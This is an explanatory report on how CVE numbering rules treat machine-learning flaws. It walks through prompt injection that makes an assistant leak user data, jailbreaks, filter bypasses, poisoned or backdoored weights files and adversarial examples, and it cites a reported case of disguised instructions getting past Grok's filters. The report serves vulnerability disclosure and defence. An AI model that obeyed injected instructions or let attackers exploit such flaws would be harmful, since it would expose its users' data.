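# CVE identifiers for machine-learning vulnerabilities, and why vendors decline to fix them

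## What a CVE identifier is, and what can be attacked in a machine-learning system

A CVE identifier is a number assigned to one publicly disclosed security flaw in a product. It consists of the letters CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-32711, and it lets software makers, customers and government agencies be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The scheme dates from 1999 and developed around ordinary software. Machine-learning systems fit it less easily because their behavior comes largely from their training data, and people who work in security disagree about how far the scheme should cover them.

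Suppose a researcher finds that text hidden in a document can make an AI assistant send the user's private data to a stranger when the user asks for a summary. The researcher reports this to the company that sells the assistant, which must decide whether the behavior is a vulnerability, whether to change the product, and whether the flaw should have a CVE identifier. The disclose.io bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a similar real report. On June 3, 2026, the security firm Adversa AI told xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, that disguised instructions could get past input filters and make an AI agent reveal the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no specifics or timetable. It had answered neither of two reminders when Adversa AI published its findings eleven weeks later.

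The company decides whether a flaw is a vulnerability, whether to repair it, and whether to assign it a CVE identifier. These decisions often agree, but any one can differ from the others. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as a state or behavior of a product that lets somebody break a security policy, whether written or implicit, so a vendor who believes that the assistant broke no such policy will take no further action. A vendor who accepts that the flaw is real may still leave it in place, perhaps because the product is out of support or because the repair would break something that customers rely on. A real flaw can also be repaired without ever getting an identifier. In August 2026 guidance quoted by *Policy Pulse*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies that the numbering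 rules exclude some vulnerabilities, including many that arise from the unique configuration of one web service, and that agencies should repair those anyway.

### From a private report to a patch

CVE-2017-9788 identifies an ordinary flaw in older versions of the Apache web server. The server did not clear a small piece of memory before reusing it, so a stranger could receive data left over from someone else's request.

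Someone who finds such a flaw normally reports it to the supplier privately and keeps quiet for an agreed period while the supplier prepares a fix. The CVE Program lists this practice among the common elements of disclosure policies but does not require it. The program authorizes organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, so the company responsible for a flaw often decides first whether it counts as one. A CNA can reserve an identifier in advance, include it in the security advisory, and publish the matching CVE Record on the same day. The record contains a description of the flaw, the affected product and versions, and links to public references.

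Some suppliers are not CNAs, and some will not request a CVE identifier. The finder can then request one from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the program and acts as its CNA of last resort. Suppliers and other finders can both use the request form on MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program*. If somebody breaks an agreed embargo, MITRE may publish the record early where defenders need it.

CVE records then go to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. For years NIST aimed to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every record, but it dropped that goal on April 15, 2026. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that its staff could not keep up, although they had processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Every record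 still enters the database, but according to IT Pro, NIST now gives priority to flaws in three groups: those in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a presidential order classes as critical. NIST has set no date for processing the rest. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. For a flaw in a commercial AI assistant, the only score on record may therefore be the vendor's, unless a user asks NIST for a second.

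*CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes how the process is largely automatic from there, with CVE Records feeding directly into scanners and the tools companies use to rank their repairs. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the Apache flaw as an example. A scanner detects that a server runs version 2.2.31, looks up that version, finds CVE-2017-9788 and raises an alert. The administrator then installs a newer version, which fixes the flaw by removing the vulnerable code. An administrator who cannot update might filter the incoming traffic or move the server to a separate part of the network. These mitigations make the flaw harder to exploit or limit the damage, but do not remove it.

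Spring and colleagues conclude that CVE identifiers drive the work of security teams more than vulnerabilities do. A scanner that looks up CVE identifiers will miss a flaw that lacks one, so it matters in practice whether a weakness in an AI model gets an identifier.

### CVE, CWE, CVSS and the NVD

Four abbreviations turn up together so often that newcomers take them for parts of one system. Different bodies run them, for different purposes.

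| Scheme | What it covers | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One vulnerability in a product, such as CVE-2017-9788 | MITRE, with funding from CISA; the CNAs assign the numbers |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of weakness, such as "buffer overflow" | MITRE |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A method for rating technical severity from 0 to 10 | FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams |
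| NVD | A database of CVE Records, some with added scores and product lists | NIST |

The distinction between CVE and CWE matters most for machine learning. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than that memory can hold, is a mistake programmers have made in many products. CWE has one entry for this type of mistake, while each occurrence can have its own CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues add a third level below these two, the instance, which is one particular computer that runs the vulnerable product. Someone can consistently accept that AI assistants as a class have a certain type of weakness, and give that type a CWE entry, while refusing to assign a separate CVE identifier for each assistant.

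The link between CVE and the NVD has mattered legally in the United States. The NVD lists only flaws that have a CVE identifier, and Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that officials usually read an order to patch all "known" vulnerabilities as meaning those in the NVD. On that reading, a federal agency had no duty to repair a flaw without an identifier. CISA's guidance of August 2026 suggests otherwise, at least for the agencies it covers.

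### Who runs the program and who pays for it

CISA is the program's only sponsor. MITRE serves as its secretariat, and the CVE Board approves its rules. The Roots are organizations between the Board and the CNAs that each oversee a group of CNAs and settle certain disputes. MITRE is also one of the top-level Roots. There were about 120 CNAs in 2020 and 502 by the end of March 2026, the latter figure according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

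The CVE program's dependence on one government contract caused a scare in April 2025, when CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE reached its end date. CISA then extended it by 11 months, to March 2026 (The Record, 2025). CISA later denied that money had been short and described the problem as "a contract administration issue". The two sides have since renegotiated. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that the new terms remove the looming expiry date and, citing unnamed sources, that the program appears to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch responsible for the program, said in April 2026 that contracts and funding were secure, but she declined to give details. Some in Congress want to make the program more secure by writing CISA's role into law through the 2027 defense bill, as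 DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*.

Volume is now the more pressing worry. Infosecurity Magazine, using figures from Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, reports 48,171 new CVE Records for 2025 and an average of 174 a day for the first months of 2026. Gamblin expected about 70,000 for the whole of 2026. That forecast already looks low, since *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the count at more than 67,000 by September 18, or over 250 a day. Any proposal to number new kinds of flaw would add to this load. CISA nevertheless wants AI companies more closely involved in the program. Cerkovnik said that they "should be better represented" in it, and an official of the European Union's cybersecurity agency said that he would welcome them as CNAs. An AI company that became a CNA would get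 the first opportunity to decide whether to number the flaws in its own products.

### The parts of a machine-learning system and the attacks on each

The assistant in the opening example combines a model with several other parts, and each part gives an attacker a different opening. Its developer gathers training data, trains the model on it, and stores the result in a weights file. This file holds the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Loading and serving code reads the file and runs the model. An application adds a chat window, user accounts and standing instructions. Connected tools let the model fetch web pages, read documents and send messages.

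In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. The aim may be to make the model worse in general or to build in a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark in an image, and then misbehaves as the attacker intended. Tampering with the weights file after training can have the same effect.

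**Training procedure.** An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gives a wrong output, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Changing a few pixels can make a model misidentify a road sign it had recognized correctly. The attack happens while the model is in use and doesn't require interfering with training, but the model is susceptible because of what the training procedure taught it to rely on.

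A model's weights file retains some of the training data, occasionally word for word. Training data leaks when an outsider gets the model to reproduce such passages, or works out from its outputs whether a certain person's record was in the data. This harms the people the data describe, who may never have used the product.

**Loading and serving code.** Some model file formats can carry program instructions along with the parameters. Opening a malicious file of this kind runs the attacker's program, which is known as code execution on loading. This is a conventional software flaw in an AI product, and so is a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, for which Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2018-10055. They note that the existing system handles such cases without difficulty. Model extraction takes place on the serving side, where a customer sends many queries, records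 the answers and uses them to train a copy of the model. Each query may be legitimate on its own, which makes it hard to identify the point at which a security policy failed.

**Application.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user, who bypasses a rule set by the developer.

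**Connected tools** expose a model to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a shared document, and the model obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. The user is the victim. Tools create this danger because they bring in text from strangers and give the model ways to send data out. The opening example is a prompt injection.

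### Why a learned flaw has no faulty line of code

The programmers who fixed the Apache flaw found where the server should have cleared its memory and added the missing step. Nobody can do the same for an adversarial example, because of how training works.

Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on an input x, where θ stands for all the parameters together. Training adjusts θ so as to make the average error over n examples small:

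(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for example xᵢ, and L measures how far the output is from it. An attacker looks for a small change δ to a single input such that f(x + δ; θ) is wrong although a person would still give the original answer. Such a change can exist even when the average of L over the training examples is low, because the attacker can search for the worst input among all those the developer did not collect.

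The code that computes f consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and it performs them correctly even on an adversarial example. If the same code runs with a different θ, that error may disappear and others may appear. There is usually no single wrong number in θ to correct, because each parameter affects the answers on many inputs. The developer can train the model further on examples of the attack, but this also changes its behavior on other inputs, and inspecting the parameters cannot prove that the weakness is gone. This report uses the term "model flaw" for a weakness that comes from the learned parameters and would persist even if all the surrounding code were perfect.

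A flaw in a machine-learning model may qualify for a CVE identifier even if no line of code is faulty. Spring and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities in a product's configuration, its implementation in code, the protocol it follows, and the underlying algorithm. Most CVE identifiers are for flaws in implementations, but CVE-2004-2761 is for a flaw in MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files. Researchers had found ways to make two different files produce the same fingerprint, and even a flawless implementation of MD5 has that weakness. The parallel with a model is imperfect because MD5 is a fixed public specification that everyone can stop using, while a model is the product of one training run, and its successor may well share the weakness.

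Prompt injection exploits both the model and the application built around it. The model learns in training to follow instructions wherever they appear, but the application's designers let the assistant read a stranger's document, hold private data and send messages in the same session. Adversa AI's researchers attributed the xAI case entirely to the application's design. They wrote, "Every control that bounds this attack sits in the harness around the agent", meaning the software that connects the model to its tools and data. They told developers that the model did not need to be fixed.

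## How the current CVE rules apply to machine-learning flaws

Adversa AI attributed the xAI flaw to the software around Grok's model, not to the model itself. The flaw can qualify for a CVE identifier either way, because the rules consider the product as a whole and what an attacker can do with it. The Board of the CVE Program approved the current rules, version 4.2.0 of the CNA Operational Rules, on August 20, 2026, and they took effect on August 25. Only one rule mentions artificial intelligence by name, so a CNA that receives a report about an AI model must otherwise apply rules written for products in general.

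In these rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation, and MAY an option. Most of the rules that decide AI cases use SHOULD, so a vendor can depart from them without violating a requirement. However, a Root MUST review serious or repeated failures to follow the rules, and the Board MAY revoke an organization's status as a CNA.

### The 2024 change that admitted AI flaws

Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA MUST NOT treat the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. The examples listed in the rule include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. The rule is part of version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which the program began drafting in mid-2022. A majority of the Board had voted for the new text by April 25, 2024, and it took effect on August 8. In its announcement to members, the CVE Program wrote that "nothing is automatically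 out of bounds". Notes from a workshop for CNAs that October, published by the CVE Program (2024), put it more informally as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The wording of rule 4.2.3 has not changed since version 4.0 took effect.

The effect on cloud services was quick. According to the workshop notes, Microsoft began publishing identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services in June 2024, even when it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to do. CVE-2024-38139 is one such identifier. Many commercial AI assistants also run on the vendor's servers, so the practice removed an obvious objection to assigning identifiers to their flaws.

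Rule 4.2.3 prohibits only decisions about CVE identifiers that are based solely on the type of technology. A vendor can't refuse to assign an identifier just because a flaw is in an AI system, but it can still argue that the flaw has no security impact, or that the researcher only bypassed a filter nobody expected to be perfect. Whether that argument is valid depends on the other rules.

### What counts as a vulnerability

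The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is harmed when secrets leak, integrity when an attacker alters data or behavior, and availability when a service stops working. The definition also covers "conditions or behaviors" that let somebody violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An implicit policy is presumably what users take for granted, for example that strangers cannot read their mail.

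Neither half of the definition mentions code, so a behavior that a model learned in training can meet it. The definition does require a security consequence, and under rule 4.1.2, CNAs likewise SHOULD NOT count conditions or behaviors without a security impact as vulnerabilities. The examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and any other breach of security policy. A wrong date from a chatbot is therefore a defect but not a vulnerability. The CVE Program's guidance for its pilot with frontier AI companies also advises against assigning an identifier when the only exposed installations are unsupported or have no real security relevance.

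Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs SHOULD treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. Version 4.0 covered this in one sentence. Version 4.2.0 adds six sub-rules, which bear directly on assistants that ship with web access, a mailbox connection and permission to act without asking. CNAs MUST make reasonable efforts to understand the default settings. They SHOULD treat a default as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behavior, or if it enables direct exploitation. They MAY decide that a consistently well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. They SHOULD NOT treat well-documented or commonly understood changes that an authorized user made to the defaults as vulnerabilities. A vendor that warns about a risky default on its download page may therefore have grounds to decline an identifier, even though the warning doesn't make the assistant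 safer.

**Bypassing a filter.** Many AI products put a filter in front of the model to catch hostile prompts, and many reports describe a way around it. Under rule 4.1.6, CNAs SHOULD NOT treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. The rule allows exceptions, such as when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability.

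The previous version of the rules, 4.1.0, which the CVE Program adopted in May 2025, gave as its example of an exception a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails to. Vendors who advertised protection against prompt injection therefore took on some risk, because a researcher could cite the advertisement when the protection failed. The 2026 text drops the example, a change the program's list of changes calls a clarification. Because the exceptions are only examples, a researcher can still argue that a product doesn't do what its vendor promised, but the rule no longer explicitly supports that argument. Researchers now have a better case if they show that the filter fails against almost any determined attacker and is therefore fundamentally ineffective.

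**Malicious products.** Under rule 4.1.7, CNAs MUST NOT treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a computer virus doesn't get a CVE identifier just for being malicious. Under rule 4.1.8, CNAs MAY treat a legitimate product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to become malicious, for example by slipping a backdoor into a software maker's update.

Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs SHOULD agree. There is no matching rule for when a supplier determines that its product has none, so a supplier's confirmation of a vulnerability carries more weight than its denial.

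### When a vulnerability gets a number

CNAs SHOULD assign an identifier to a vulnerability if they have reasonable evidence that it exists, it is public or likely to become public, and the product is within their scope. Under Rule 4.2.2.2, CNAs SHOULD both disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the CNA or the supplier need to act or assess their risk.

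A vendor may have to assign a CVE identifier to a flaw in a hosted AI service even if it retrains the model overnight and customers have nothing to install. The potential for significant harm may be reason enough, and so may customers' need to assess their own risk, such as whether the assistant leaked their documents before the fix. According to the announcement of the 2024 rules, CNAs still decide what "significant harm" means, which leaves the vendor a good deal of discretion.

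Rule 4.2.7 is the most relevant to flaws that vendors decline to fix. Under it, CNAs SHOULD assign identifiers to vulnerabilities, not to fixes, whether or not a fix is available. A vendor that acknowledges a flaw but cannot train it out of the model therefore has no reason under this rule to withhold an identifier. If the vendor partly fixes the flaw, the CNA MAY treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability under rule 4.2.8, and MAY give it a new identifier or keep the existing one.

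Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a good-faith effort and still cannot reach a clear decision should "err on the side of assignment". The stated reason is that an identifier lets people find and discuss the issue even if they end up calling it merely "vulnerability-like". This helps a reporter with a borderline case only if the CNA admits to doubt, so the rule does not apply when a vendor is confident that the model behaved as designed.

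### How many numbers one flaw gets

A language model may be vulnerable to thousands of differently worded attacks, and hundreds of products may use the same model. This is often why people fear a flood of CVE identifiers for AI flaws, a concern the counting rules partly address.

The basic test for counting vulnerabilities is whether they are independently fixable, meaning that someone could repair one and leave the other. Under rule 4.1.9, CNAs SHOULD consider this when they decide whether they have one vulnerability or several. Despite its name, the test does not require a flaw to be fixable to receive an identifier. If the CNA is uncertain whether two issues are independently fixable, it SHOULD assign a single identifier. Such uncertainty is normal with learned behavior, because retraining a model against one hostile prompt also affects its responses to others. On that reading, a hundred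 wordings of the same attack on one model would share one identifier.

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality or specification of another product. Suppose twenty companies build e-mail assistants on the same language model, and all twenty leak mail through prompt injection. If there is a secure way to use the model, the CNA MUST assign a separate identifier to each known vulnerable assistant, because each company could have built its product safely. If there is no secure way, the CNA MUST assign one identifier for all twenty. If the CNA is uncertain whether a secure way exists, it SHOULD assign a separate identifier to each.

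Whether the model or the application is at fault therefore affects how many CVE identifiers are assigned. Adversa AI held that developers could contain the xAI attack through the design of the surrounding software. If so, there is a secure way to use the model, and every assistant that lacks those controls needs its own identifier. A researcher who believes that no design can make a model safe with text from untrusted sources would expect only one identifier for all of them. However, the CVE Program drafted the rule with software libraries and protocols in mind, and nobody has settled whether a model counts as "functionality" in this sense. It seems to, since an application calls a model much as it calls a library.

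A company that builds an application on someone else's model has a related duty. If it is a CNA and learns of a vulnerability in an upstream component, it MUST notify the supplier and, if that supplier is also a CNA, let it decide first. So if an application maker traced a leak to the model itself, and the model's developer was a CNA, the developer would decide first.

### First finding: a model file runs code when someone loads it

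A user downloads a model from a public site and opens it with a popular loading library. The file runs the uploader's program on the user's computer.

The product here is the library. The attacker gains access to a machine, so the finding meets the definition of a vulnerability and passes the impact test in rule 4.1.2. The CNA's decision then depends on the library's settings. If the library has a safe mode that should block embedded code and the file gets past it, the implementation has a specific fault, and the CNA SHOULD assign a CVE ID once the flaw is public or about to be. The same applies if the library runs embedded code by default without making this clear to users. If the user had switched off a well-documented safe mode, the CNA SHOULD NOT count the finding as a vulnerability.

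The rules settle all of these outcomes and leave the CNA a choice in only one case, a library that runs embedded code by default and whose documentation has carried a public warning for years. The CNA SHOULD count this default as a vulnerability because it enables direct exploitation, but MAY decline because it is well documented and widely known, and the rules do not rank these two provisions.

If fifty applications contain the same faulty library code, the CNA MUST NOT assign more than one CVE identifier for all of them. A malicious file gets no identifier if it is general-purpose malicious code.

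### Second finding: a jailbreak that affects only the user's own session

A user finds a prompt that makes a chatbot write something its developer trained it to refuse. The text appears on the user's own screen. The prompt exposes nobody else's data, and the service keeps running for other customers.

The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and violations of a security policy. When a user gets a model to discuss a topic its developer has forbidden, confidentiality and availability are intact. The model's integrity has arguably suffered, since it no longer behaves as its developer intended, but the user has altered only an answer that no one else receives. Whether the flaw qualifies therefore depends on whether the developer's list of forbidden topics is a security policy, which no rule specifies.

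Rule 4.1.6 weakens the reporter's case. Refusal training and output filters catch most forbidden requests but miss some, which roughly fits the phrase "inherently imperfect", so a vendor can argue that a jailbreak is the kind of bypass CNAs SHOULD NOT count. The argument is stronger for filters than for refusal training, because "detection" describes what a filter does but only loosely describes a model trained to refuse.

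A reporter might reply by analogy with rule 4.1.4, which says that CNAs SHOULD NOT count physical attacks on a device as vulnerabilities unless a specific security feature, supported claim or policy protects the device against them. If a phone maker promises that its phone will erase itself after several failed login attempts, a way to avoid the erasure is a vulnerability. By the same logic, a developer who promises that its model will never explain how to make a nerve agent has turned a content rule into a security claim. The analogy has some merit, but the rule covers only physical attacks, and the 2026 revision removed the comparable wording on detection.

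The CVE Program's AI working group made a similar distinction at the October 2024 workshop. According to the notes, CNAs do not assign identifiers for poor responses from a language model, but a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant one. The group also observed that AI companies generally don't specify what their models will refuse to produce. This vagueness benefits the companies, because it's hard to show that a model has violated an unstated policy.

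On the most natural reading of the rules, a CNA can decline to assign this jailbreak an identifier, but a CNA that finds the question unclear SHOULD assign one under rule 4.4.3. The outcome changes if the same prompt also lets the user read another customer's files or use a tool without permission, because the attacker has then gained unauthorized access, regardless of any forbidden text the model produces.

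### Third finding: a prompt injection sends out another person's data

This is the assistant from the opening example, which leaks the user's private data when it summarizes a stranger's document.

The attacker has gained access that nobody granted, so confidentiality has failed and the assistant has breached an implicit policy. If the attack works with the product's default settings, it exposes a vulnerability under the rules, and CNAs SHOULD assign an identifier once the vulnerability is public or about to become public. The vendor MUST NOT refuse to assign one simply because the product is an AI, and it SHOULD NOT wait for a fix before doing so.

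The vendor can still reply in three ways, and the rules do not settle all of them. The first reply is that the researcher merely evaded an imperfect filter. Rule 4.1.6 concerns the ability to get past a filter, but the finding here is the leak that followed. In ordinary software, a flaw in a web server is still a flaw even if an attacker must first get past a virus scanner to exploit it.

A vendor may also say that the user chose to connect the mailbox. If the connection was off by default and the documentation explained the danger, the vendor can cite the sub-rule on changes by an authorized user. The sub-rule could be read either way here, but the setting doesn't seem to be the flaw, because the user authorized the assistant to read mail on their behalf and did not authorize senders to give it orders. A CNA could reasonably disagree if the documentation had described this exact attack.

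Finally, the vendor may attribute the flaw to the company that trained the model. Rule 4.2.14 and the duty to defer upstream then determine who assigns CVE IDs and how many, but not whether the vulnerability exists. CNAs have already assigned IDs to flaws of this sort. One is a GitLab flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue through prompt injection, recorded in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response center.

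### Fourth finding: a backdoored weights file

A research group publishes a model that recognizes faces at secure entrances. Someone replaces the weights file on the download site with an altered copy, which works normally except that it admits anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses.

The impact is clear because an intruder gets through the door. Rule 4.1.8 closely fits this case. When a supply-chain compromise makes a legitimate product malicious, CNAs MAY determine that this is a vulnerability, but they don't have to. If a CNA does, it SHOULD disclose the vulnerability and assign an identifier under rule 4.2.2.2, which covers vulnerabilities that require action by others, because everyone who downloaded the file needs to replace it. The record must also identify at least one affected product, and here there is a definite one to name. Even NVIDIA, which otherwise sees little use for CVE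 identifiers on models, accepts that deliberately backdoored models may warrant tracking at the model level.

The rule does not clearly cover slight variations of this case. If the attacker poisoned the training data, so that the first release already contained the backdoor, it is debatable whether anybody "modified" the product, since no clean version ever existed. The rule's purpose suggests that it should still apply, because customers are in the same position either way. If the uploader built a malicious model from scratch and offered it under an invented name, the case resembles malware, and CNAs MUST NOT assign CVE IDs to general-purpose malware. If academics published the backdoored model to demonstrate the attack, another rule forbids a CVE ID because it excludes flaws that somebody deliberately built in for education or research.

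The rules are harder to apply to copies of a model. Developers routinely take a published model, train it a little further for their own purpose and publish the result, and a backdoor may survive the extra training. Under rule 4.2.13, products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code share one identifier. The rule's term is "vulnerable code", and a weights file is a list of numbers, which may not qualify. If parameters count as code, all the descendants share one identifier, but if they do not, or if the CNA is uncertain, each descendant SHOULD get its own. A popular model can have thousands of descendants, so the CVE program will eventually need to decide whether parameters count as code.

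The CVE rules are harder to apply to adversarial examples than to any of these findings, and the case for assigning CVE identifiers to adversarial examples depends on arguments that are only implicit in the rules.

### What a reporter can do after a refusal

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first opportunity to decide whether to assign an identifier. In its 2024 announcement, the CVE Program wrote that it would not contact companies that are not CNAs to offer them first refusal, and it urged every company to become a CNA "so they can control the message".

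What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public.

| State of the flaw | The vendor's answer | What follows | Time limit in the CNA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | It won't assign, has announced in advance that it won't, or stays silent for 72 hours | A Root MUST determine whether a vulnerability exists; if so, it MUST direct another CNA to assign | As quickly as possible, and at most 72 hours after learning of the refusal |
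| Not public | There is no vulnerability | The requester MUST follow the guidance on disputes | None |
| Not public | There is a vulnerability, but it won't assign | A requester that is a CNA with suitable scope MAY assign, or MAY ask a CNA of last resort to do so | None |

If everyone keeps to the schedule, a vendor's silence can therefore delay a CVE number for a public flaw by about six days at most. The Root makes its own determination, but it may agree with the vendor, which leaves the reporter with a dispute.

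Someone who has kept the flaw private is in a weaker position. The vendor MUST respond "in a timely manner" to a request for an identifier, but the rules set no deadline and no Root intervenes automatically. A researcher who privately reports a prompt injection and is told that the assistant works as intended faces a dispute of uncertain length, whereas publishing the attack would require a Root to look at it within days. This gives researchers an incentive to publish early, which is strongest where vendors most often deny that there is any vulnerability. The program surely did not intend this incentive, and it has reason to treat public flaws differently because they expose users immediately.

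The third row of the table is new in 2026. Under the two previous versions, every refusal over an unpublished flaw went to dispute, even if both sides agreed that the flaw was real. Now the route is shorter if the refusing party accepts the flaw but won't assign it a CVE ID than if it denies that the flaw is a vulnerability. The rule's wording is awkward, and it is unclear whether a researcher who is not a CNA may use the route to a CNA of last resort. A strict reading confines both options to CNAs. But the change was meant to spare people a dispute when they have nothing to dispute, which favors a broader reading that includes researchers.

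Version 4.2.0 also addresses some companies' practice of accepting reports only through a program whose terms forbid the researcher to publish. CNAs MUST now offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict the work needed to assign and publish it. A CNA that does not effectively waives its right of first refusal, and the requester MAY go to another CNA. Participants in the 2024 workshop had listed non-disclosure agreements, threats and lawsuits among the behavior they did not want from CNAs.

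Disputes follow a separate policy. The CNA rules establish only that anyone who disagrees with a determination, an assignment or the content of a record MAY dispute it, and that CNAs SHOULD first try to resolve the matter with the people concerned. At the workshop, a participant pointed out that the program gives vendors no way to block an assignment: if a vendor declines to write the record, somebody else will, and the vendor can then dispute that record. When a CNA marks a record as disputed, the record stays public with a "disputed" tag, and the CNA MUST supply an explanation.

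Some records stay in that state permanently, and the Board is divided about whether this is a problem. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1, some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to leave both views on the record and let readers judge based on their own circumstances. The second approach has some appeal for AI flaws, because an administrator who has connected an assistant to payroll data may care about a behavior that its vendor regards as normal. However, it doesn't help with automated scanning, which requires a yes-or-no answer.

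The deadlines are also workable only if the people who must meet them have time. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the surge of flaws that AI tools are finding in all kinds of software. Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort, which often have to decide with incomplete technical information and depend on suppliers for knowledge of the product. Some participants described a tenfold increase in vulnerability reports. A disputed claim about a hosted AI model would be among the slowest to resolve, because the company that refused to assign the CVE identifier is often the only one that can examine the model.

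### The program's own guidance on AI

The CVE Program has known since 2024 that its general rules don't settle how to handle AI cases. Its AI working group grew out of a few informal meetings that spring and summer, and on August 21, 2024, the Board asked for a charter and a formal vote (CVE Program, 2024). By the October workshop, the group had a chair and a list of questions, which Erick Galinkin and Scott Lawler presented. They asked what it means for a model to have a vulnerability, and whether the program should cover an attack on the wider system that succeeds while the model functions as intended, a description that fits many prompt injections.

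The group also discussed whether a model that writes insecure code should get an identifier. According to the notes, the same model produces both secure and insecure code, so proof may require statistics over many answers, whereas an ordinary report needs one demonstration. The notes also describe the purpose of CVE identifiers as recognizing vulnerabilities and "holding code providers accountable", which would be an odd fit for a flaw that appears in one answer out of fifty.

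Written guidance has taken longer. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for January 8 mention a document in preparation that would guide the program's messages to CNAs once the Board reached consensus. By April the document had become an "AI Playbook", and the CVE Program (2025) planned to review a first draft on May 12, along with a proposal for AI tags on CVE Records. Later minutes give July 7 as the new date for the first draft. Meanwhile, the group collected a sample of existing AI-related identifiers to share with the people who maintain CWE and CVSS.

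On October 1, 2025, the Board discussed a draft for organizations that release products containing AI. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on model deserialization bugs, which are the kind of fault described in the first finding. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the working group stressed that the problem is usually in the software built on a model rather than the model itself. Board members asked for precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, and they had not decided whether to publish the result as a white paper or a blog post.

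The group's emphasis suggests that the program is most comfortable with the first and third findings, where a conventional product surrounds the model and someone other than the attacker is harmed. It gives little help with the jailbreak or with models derived from a backdoored one. Version 4.2.0 of the rules followed ten months later, and its list of changes has no entry on AI. The playbook is also absent from the further documents that the rules recommend to CNAs. In unusual cases, CNAs SHOULD consult other CNAs, Roots and people who know the vulnerability. If those discussions produce a consensus about a "vulnerability-like" issue, the program MUST consider whether to change its rules.

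## The case for giving model flaws CVE identifiers

The fullest argument for giving model flaws CVE identifiers begins with adversarial examples, which are among the hardest flaws to fit into the CVE rules. Spring and three colleagues made it in 2020 at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes vulnerability reports between finders and suppliers and is itself a CNA. Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers, first for a training algorithm and then for a particular trained model. They thought many of the resulting changes would benefit both security teams and machine-learning researchers, but they made no final recommendation for or against.

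### A vulnerability note with no vendor

The first experiment used gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the average error. On March 19, 2020, CERT/CC published a note about gradient descent, numbered VU#425163 in its own series. In it, CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence what a network trained this way classifies can force it to make arbitrary mistakes.

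In CERT/CC's formal definition, the attacker keeps the change to the input below a set limit and chooses which wrong label the network gives. Finding such a change takes between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC gives three examples. An attacker can make a speech recognizer transcribe an audio clip as any text they like. Specially made eyeglass frames can cause a face-recognition system to identify the wearer as someone else. In a 2019 demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

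CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training (adding altered inputs to the training data), but warned that this makes attacks much harder and does not guarantee safety. It also recommended ordinary layers of protection around the model. Because the note described no particular product, CERT/CC notified no vendors. It left the severity score blank and listed no CVE identifier.

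### The note under the 2020 rules

Spring and colleagues then asked whether CERT/CC could have assigned a CVE identifier under version 3.0 of the CNA rules. Three of the four had helped write the note, so they were partly judging their own work.

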